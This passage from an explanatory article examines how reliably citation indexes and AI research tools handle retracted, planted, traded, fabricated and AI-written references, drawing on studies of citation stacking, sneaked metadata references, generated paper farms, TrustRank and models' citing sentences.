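The scoring was strict, and an answer that called a retracted paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong. But the overviews and article lists alone could mislead a reader. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, and SciSpace for 8. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some of the research tools use databases that are rarely updated with new retractions.

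An AI system can avoid a retracted paper without detecting the retraction. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a 2025 test with questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell papers, ChatGPT's answers relied on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3's 53 times and DeepSeek's once. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers because it did not find them. Chatbots are also unreliable at screening reference lists for retractions. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 publications, in which the same prompt produced different results on different runs.

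### Would a retraction database solve the problem?

Crossref now distributes Retraction Watch's database of retractions, so an AI system could look up each source before citing it. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend this kind of check but did not test it. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on how often they cite retracted work without a warning, which would at least show whether such a check works.

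The closest available evidence is an experiment by Gracia on European Union laws that contained officially corrected errors. Five models were given the original and corrected versions of a passage and had to choose the one that applies. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. When each version was dated and labelled as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99 per cent of the time, and the smallest was right 65 per cent of the time. The labels made the task very easy, but a retraction notice is just as explicit, so a capable model that receives one should be able to use it. Making sure that the model receives the notice is harder.

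A lookup can miss a retraction if the AI system cites a preprint or an archived copy, which may have a different identifier from the retracted article. It also covers only the cited paper. If the journal retracted paper A, paper B would still recommend the injection based on A, and B's own record would show no retraction. The checker also has to look up the sources B relies on.

Journals don't normally retract a paper just because a later study contradicts it. A retraction database wouldn't list paper A, so the AI system could pass every check and still cite it for a benefit that paper C disputes.

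### What silence means

Suppose the person with the painful knee finds no retraction, and no mention of a problem in several later papers that cite the AI system's source. The table shows how reassuring this is. It uses the two rates of acknowledgement from above and assumes that each citing author decides independently whether to mention the failure or retraction.

| Later citing papers read | Chance that none mentions a failed replication (12% do) | Chance that none mentions a retraction (5.4% do) |
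|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 95% |
| 5 | 53% | 76% |
| 10 | 28% | 57% |
| 20 | 8% | 33% |

If she began with a 50 per cent chance that a replication had failed, five citing papers that didn't mention a failure would lower it only to 35 per cent. Twenty would lower it to 7 per cent, but few papers have twenty citations from after the event. The median retracted paper in Gracia's sample had one. Authors who copy references from each other are also likely to repeat each other's omissions, so the real chances of missing a failure are higher than the table shows.

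The calculation also assumes that somebody has tested the claim. If nobody has, authors have no failure to mention, and a reader can't tell from their silence whether the claim is untested or has survived several attempts to refute it. Lawyers have a similar problem with KeyCite, which gave no flag to 77 per cent of the cases in the LexisNexis comparison. Many courts may have followed an unflagged case, or they may have ignored it. A "followed" label is better evidence than the absence of a red flag, just as a successful replication by another team is better evidence than an entry with no reported problems in a citation index.

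She should also search by topic for later trials of the injection, because a trial that found no relief may not cite paper A.

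## What happens to the signal when references are planted, traded or written by AI?

A citation index can help someone check an AI system's claim because the authors who made its links weren't trying to influence a check run years later, even though some may have copied a reference or misread a source. The links become weaker evidence when people plant references to raise a citation count, or when an AI model picks the references and writes the sentences around them.

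### Traded citations

The Journal Impact Factor counts only citations to a journal's articles from the previous two years, so a second journal can raise it quickly by citing those articles in bulk. Researchers call this citation stacking. Clarivate withholds the impact factor from journals whose citations it judges anomalous, and publishes a list of them each year. One pair listed for 2023 is *Optik*, a large journal, and the much smaller *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, calculated that 99.5 per cent of *Optik*'s citations to the smaller journal went to articles from the two years that count.

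Such pairs are hard to find from outside. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) proposed CIDRE, a program that estimates how many citations two journals should exchange given their fields and sizes, and looks for groups that exchange far more. CIDRE found more than half of the journals that Clarivate had suspended. But when Mohasel Arjomandi ran it on open data, it found none of 15 pairs that Clarivate had named between 2018 and 2023.

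Some of these failures came from missing data, because several publishers don't deposit their reference lists. The *Optik* failure came from the method. CIDRE drops any journal if excess citations make up less than 15 per cent of the citations it receives and less than 15 per cent of those it gives. They made up 83 per cent of the citations the smaller Ukrainian journal received but only 5.7 per cent of those *Optik* gave. Once CIDRE had dropped *Optik*, the Ukrainian journal had no partner left. A version that uses only the citations a journal receives flagged 10 of 28 journals listed for stacking (36 per cent), compared with 7 per cent of unlisted journals of similar size. A flag doesn't prove misconduct, since a society's two journals may have good reasons to cite each other.

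Authors can also buy citations. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' trade body ALPSP, describes companies that sell packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations. To test such a service, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, used a language model to write 20 papers under an invented author's name, created a Google Scholar profile for that author, and bought 50 citations.

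They also examined five real profiles with suspicious citation patterns, looking at the ten papers that cited each author most. In 18 of these 50 papers, the references to the author appeared only in the bibliography and never in the text. One of the 18 was two pages long and listed 29 such references. To find such profiles, Ibrahim and colleagues propose the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite the author at least n times. Very few of 900 randomly chosen authors scored above 10, while the five suspicious profiles scored between 23 and 45. Some Nobel laureates also score above 40, but laureates and other highly cited scientists never got more than a fifth of their citations in bulk.

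### References that exist only in the database

A planted reference doesn't need to appear in a paper. Publishers register their reference lists with Crossref, which passes them to other indexes without checking them against the articles. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) found that somebody had added extra references at registration. In three journals from one publisher, at least 5,978 of the 65,836 registered references (9 per cent) were not in the articles, and these mainly benefited two authors. One article had seven references of its own but 47 in Crossref. The Dimensions index listed 13 planted references for it and none of the seven real ones.

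A second, much larger case came to light in July 2024, when a reader noticed that an article from April already had 237 citations. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, traced the pattern to 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 records from one journal, all citing that same journal. The article that gained most received at least 6,059 of them, and OpenAlex credited it with about 1,800 citations. There is no reason to think its authors were responsible.

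A program can detect sneaked references by searching an article's full text for each registered reference and flagging those with no close match. But it has to check each article separately, and nobody knows how common sneaked references are elsewhere.

### Generated papers

Language models have made it easy to produce the citing papers themselves. Twenty papers that all cite one another produce 20 × 19 = 380 citations. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, began with a paper that falsely named one of them as a co-author. It led them to five accounts on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers, and to 2,988 papers these accounts had uploaded. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author had 436 citations on the site, 224 of them from such groups.

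The groups are good evidence of coordination, but their number is uncertain. Erdoğan and colleagues could collect only about a quarter of the references, so some lists that look identical may differ in the rest. They also note that an author in these groups may not have paid for anything, since a seller may cite other people to make the pattern look natural.

It can be impossible to tell who is behind such papers. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes preprints that reworded real articles, apparently with AI, and listed authors who don't exist. The two researchers who gained the most citations from them denied involvement and asked for the papers to be taken down. One of the scientists who uncovered the network pointed out that somebody could plant citations to a colleague's work to discredit that colleague.

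Most planted references would waste the time of the person with the painful knee without misleading her. If she opens a paper that supposedly cites paper A and finds no sentence about A, she can ignore it. Programs that use only the links are easier to fool. Suppose that 30 generated papers all cite A together with an unrelated paper X, which nobody else cites. Paper A then has 33 citations, and its co-citation score with X is

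30 / √(33 × 30) = 0.95.

The genuine score for A and C, the larger trial that contradicts A, was only 0.58. Methods that give influential papers more weight have the same weakness.

### Citations to suspected predatory journals

Journals that publish anything for a fee are a convenient place for planted references, but authors also cite them without any intent to manipulate. In *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, Florath (2026) measured how often papers submitted to arXiv in 2025 cite such journals. Florath used the reference files of 167,727 submissions and kept only the 8.7 million entries that the submissions cited. Of these, 5,911 (about one in 1,475) were to a journal, conference or publisher on at least one of nine lists of suspected predatory outlets.

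A stricter measure also weighs evidence that the outlet is legitimate. By this measure, 2,197 references were to predatory outlets, or 0.051 per cent of the 4.3 million the program could classify. About 1.15 per cent of submissions contained at least one such reference.

Neither figure is reliable because the lists disagree so much. Florath removed each list in turn and checked how often the references that list had matched were still judged "predatory" on the remaining evidence.

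| List | References matched | Still predatory without the list |
|---|---|---|
| KSCIEN, publishers | 102 | 98.0% |
| predatoryjournals.org | 121 | 94.2% |
| Beall's List | 2,320 | 63.6% |
| Algerian national list | 4,125 | 19.8% |
| KSCIEN, conferences | 53 | 0.0% |

Agreement with other sources doesn't prove a list right, and mistaken identity can cause errors. The Algerian list matched 1,719 references to the genuine *Journal of Scientific Computing*, but its entry seems to refer to a clone that uses the same name under a different serial number. Such errors affected 19.6 per cent of the references that first received the stricter verdict, and Florath removed those references from the count.

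The rates are low, but they come mostly from computer science, physics and mathematics and may not hold for research on knee injections. The program found no confident match for 26 per cent of the cited entries. A reference to a predatory journal is also rarely an endorsement. In an earlier study that Florath cites, 97.3 per cent of 9,995 sentences citing articles in such journals were neutral.

### How search engines dealt with planted links

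Web search engines met the same problem earlier. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank pages, gives a page a high score if pages with high scores link to it. The scores satisfy

r = αTr + (1 − α)u.

Here r is the list of scores. The entry T(i, j) is 1 divided by the number of links on page j if page j links to page i, and 0 otherwise, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The list u gives every page the same small starting amount. The probability that an imagined reader follows a random link, rather than jumping to a page chosen at random from the whole web, is α, usually about 0.85.

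Because u is uniform, every new page has a small score even if nobody links to it. A spammer can therefore raise a target page's score by creating m pages that all link to it. If nobody else links to the target, its score is 1 + αm times that of a page without incoming links, or 86 times for 100 pages.

In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed replacing u with a list that is zero except on a small set of pages that experts have vetted, so the reader in the picture jumps only to those pages. As *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) explains, the method assumes that good pages rarely link to bad ones. A program finds candidates for the vetted set by looking for pages from which a reader can reach many others, and people then inspect the candidates for spam.

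The four knee papers show how this would affect science. The table gives each paper's score as a multiple of D's, with α = 0.85. In the second column, somebody has uploaded 100 papers that cite only paper B, the overview that recommends the injection. In the third, the 100 papers remain, but D, the review, is the only vetted paper.

| Paper | PageRank | PageRank with 100 planted papers | TrustRank from D |
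|---|---|---|---|
| A (small trial, relief) | 3.4 | 75.6 | 0.8 |
| B (recommends the injection) | 1.6 | 86.6 | 0.2 |
| C (larger trial, no relief) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| D (review) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The planted papers greatly raise B's score, and A's too, because B cites A. Under TrustRank the planted papers have no effect, because no vetted paper leads to them. But A still scores about twice as high as C, which contradicts it. A paper has to cite the work it criticises, and so passes some of its own score on to that work.

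*Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (2026) addresses part of this problem by weighting each link by its citation intent. References that reuse a method or offer evidence count for more than background references, and a group of papers looks more suspicious if the weights lower its scores. This should help against references planted without a purpose in the text, though a language model could easily write a sentence that gives them one.

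### Who would choose the vetted papers?

The vetted set can't be chosen by citation counts, because manipulators change those counts. *Screening articles by citation reputation* (2025) makes this point about journals and considers using outside information, such as the prestige of the universities where a journal's authors work. But using prestige would favour rich institutions, and it was a poor guide to reliability in the studies of quotation errors and replication.

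Clarivate's selection of journals for the Web of Science is an obvious candidate, but it would exclude much of the world's research because nearly all its articles are in English. It would also give one company great influence over which research counts as trustworthy. National lists avoid that problem but create others, as the Algerian list shows. Two committees would probably choose quite different sets.

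A small set for a single question is easier to defend. For the knee injection, specialists could start from systematic reviews that list their search methods and excluded trials, and publish their selection so that others can object to it. They would need to add to the set regularly, because references lead only to older work. A sound trial from last month scores zero until a vetted paper, or one that a vetted paper leads to, cites it.

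### When an AI model writes the citing sentence

A vetted set doesn't help if respected authors let AI models choose their references. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, studied how such references would differ from human ones. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing, removed one sentence containing citations at a time, and asked six models to fill each gap. The 63,944 removed sentences contained 132,913 citations.

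For each gap, the model received the sentences immediately before and after it, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works the authors had cited. It had to name the same number of real papers and write the missing sentence. The papers with gaps all appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled the human and AI sentences as supporting, contrasting or mentioning, without seeing the titles of the cited works. In one gap, the human authors wrote that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that language models can show "emergent Theory of Mind-like capabilities".

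| | Human authors | The six models |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting sentences | 21% | 20–41% |
| Contrasting sentences | 19% | 10.7–17.2% |
| Human criticism that the model also wrote as criticism | – | 34.6–50.6% |
| Human criticism that became endorsement | – | 12.5–31.1% |
| Human endorsement that became criticism | – | 3.6–7.6% |

The labels could be biased, since a model assigned them. But a second model labelled even fewer of the AI sentences as critical, at 5 to 10 per cent. Three people also labelled a small sample. By majority vote, they labelled 26 per cent of the human sentences as contrasting and 37 per cent as supporting, compared with 18 and 55 per cent of GPT-5.1's.

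The task also forced the models to guess what the authors wanted to say. An unsure model might default to the most common kind of sentence, which only mentions a work. That would explain the loss of criticism but not the extra support, which five of the six models showed. GPT-5.1's results changed little when it was given the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract, or when it could search the web. In a sample where a third of the human sentences were contrasting, about 10 per cent of GPT-5.1's were, with or without search.

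The results are better evidence of what models write by default than of what ends up in print, because an author who asks for help usually knows whether she disagrees with a source and can say so. The contrasting label also covers rival methods that a paper improves on, so much of the lost "criticism" was comparison rather than dispute about facts. The models were GPT-5.1 and others of its age or older, and newer ones may behave differently.

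A reader of citing sentences would then learn less from finding no contrasting ones. If 19 per cent of sentences are contrasting, the chance that a set of ten includes no contrasting sentence is 0.81^10, or 12 per cent. At 10.7 per cent, the lowest rate among the six models, the chance is 32 per cent.

### Who gains from references that AI chooses

Liu and colleagues found that the models also chose better-known works, with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works humans had cited for the same purpose. The gap was widest for supporting sentences and much smaller for contrasting ones, where two models chose less-cited works than humans did. The works the models chose for contrasting sentences were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the humans' choices. This is partly because the models hadn't seen the latest research, but even among works from before 2024, they favoured older work most strongly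 when writing contrasting sentences.

The models' choices were more independent in one respect. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 per cent of cases, compared with at most 1.6 per cent for any model. This may not be an improvement, even though claims that rest on separate groups of authors replicate more often. Authors who use the same model will tend to receive the same famous papers, which makes their reference lists depend on one another in a new way.

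Fabricated references give credit to well-known people too. Zhao and colleagues tried to match the authors named in fabricated references on arXiv to real researchers. They were 22 per cent less likely to find a match than for real references. The researchers they did match had on average 69 per cent more publications and 58 per cent more citations than those named in comparable real references, and were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a male name.

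In papers with fabricated references, the real references also favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI suggested many of these too, and that most of the shift in credit therefore comes from references to works that exist. That is plausible, but they compared papers by date, field and length of reference list, not by the authors' experience. People who cite fabricated works have usually published much less than their peers, and newcomers may rely on famous papers whether or not they use AI.

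If the pattern holds, a well-known early trial like paper A will collect more and more links, while a later, obscure trial that contradicts it will be harder to find.

### Checking AI against AI

These effects can form a loop. For example, an AI system misreads paper A and writes that the injection helps people with severe arthritis. An author copies the sentence and its reference into a review, and the index records the link. Somebody checking a new AI answer then finds the same claim in the review and takes this as confirmation. Developers may also train the next model on the review. Zhao and colleagues warn of this risk with fabricated references, because developers often train models on the open collections that now contain them.

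An example shows how quickly agreement loses its value. Suppose human authors who cite A would repeat a correct statement about it 60 per cent of the time and make one particular mistake only 2 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the AI model repeats its own statement 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the statement is correct.

| Share of citing sentences from that model | Agreement if the statement is right | Agreement if it is wrong | Ratio |
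|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| 20% | 64% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 70% | 41% | 1.7 |

The percentages are invented, but the ratio would fall in the same way with other percentages. If AI wrote none of the sentences, one agreeing sentence multiplies the odds that the statement is right by 30. If the model wrote a fifth of them, an agreeing sentence multiplies the odds by less than 4. Further agreement from the same model adds almost nothing, just as five papers that repeat one trial's result contain only one finding.

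The loop can form without bad intentions, and it is hard to detect because readers usually can't tell which sentences a model wrote.

### Using only links from before 2023

One remedy would be to count only links that authors made before 2023. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so an older citing sentence, though it may be wrong, can't have come from a system like the ones under test. In the example above, the cut-off would bring the ratio back to 30.

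Filtering by publication date wouldn't remove older kinds of manipulation. Researchers found the first sneaked references in 2022, and Clarivate listed journals for citation stacking years before that. The filter also depends on correct dates, so an archived copy of an index from 2022 would be safer than a current one with the later papers removed.

The bigger problem is that the cut-off would remove recent criticism. In Liu and colleagues' sample, the works that human authors contrasted with their own were on average only 2.25 years old. In a field that moves this fast, the cut-off would remove much of the criticism of anything published in 2021 or 2022, and a paper from 2024 would have no usable links. Medicine moves more slowly, so the cut-off would keep all four knee papers, but it would exclude a large 2025 trial of the injection. It would also exclude retraction notices from the last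 few years.

A better rule would treat agreement and criticism differently. The checker could count agreement only from sentences written before 2023, because later agreement may just repeat earlier text. She could follow up criticism from any year, because a critical paper with its own data gives her evidence to examine, whether a person or an AI wrote the sentences. She would still have to check that the data are real. None of the studies described here has tested either rule.

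### What journals, conferences and arXiv do about it

Clarivate's main sanction is to withhold a journal's impact factor. It also excluded about 300 researchers from its list of highly cited researchers in 2021 and about 550 in 2022, which Besançon and colleagues attribute to evidence of citation manipulation. The sanctions can come late. The method that Mohasel Arjomandi tested flagged the journal *Granular Computing* in every year from 2016 to 2020, and Clarivate listed it as suppressed for 2023. Clarivate has suppressed some journals more than once, so the penalty doesn't always deter. Suppression also leaves the citations in the index, where a checker will still find them.

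Preprint servers mostly act after a complaint. SSRN removed all 15 of the fake articles that Retraction Watch asked about, but it removed the last four only after receiving the questions. Google Scholar has been slower. Richardson (2025) complained in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that it still appeared to have done nothing, almost a year after a cat named Larry Richardson became the most highly cited cat on the site. At least one suspicious profile has since disappeared from Google Scholar. Retraction Watch's *How to juice your Google Scholar h-index, preprint by preprint* (2025) describes a researcher who uploaded ten short documents to a preprint server in two days and whose citations rose from around 100 in 2023 to 629 in 2024.

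arXiv moderators screen submissions with the help of software. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that, by August 2025, 2.2 per cent of the references in them were fabricated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. The screening therefore removes some of the worst manuscripts, but it isn't meant to audit references, and most of the fabricated ones get through.

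Peer review doesn't stop fabricated references either. Zhao and colleagues cite a report by the company GPTZero of 100 hallucinations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. The highest-impact biomedical journals had the fewest fabricated references and the lowest-impact ones had the most, but impact made no consistent difference across the wide range in between. Many journals now have rules on the use of AI, but He and Bu, in a 2026 article that Zhao and colleagues also cite, concluded that these rules had failed to curb the surge in AI-assisted writing.

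None of this work compares a journal or conference before and after it began checking every reference, which would be the most direct evidence that such a policy works. Even a perfect check would catch only references to invented works. It would miss bought references to real papers, as well as sneaked references, which enter the record after the editors have finished.
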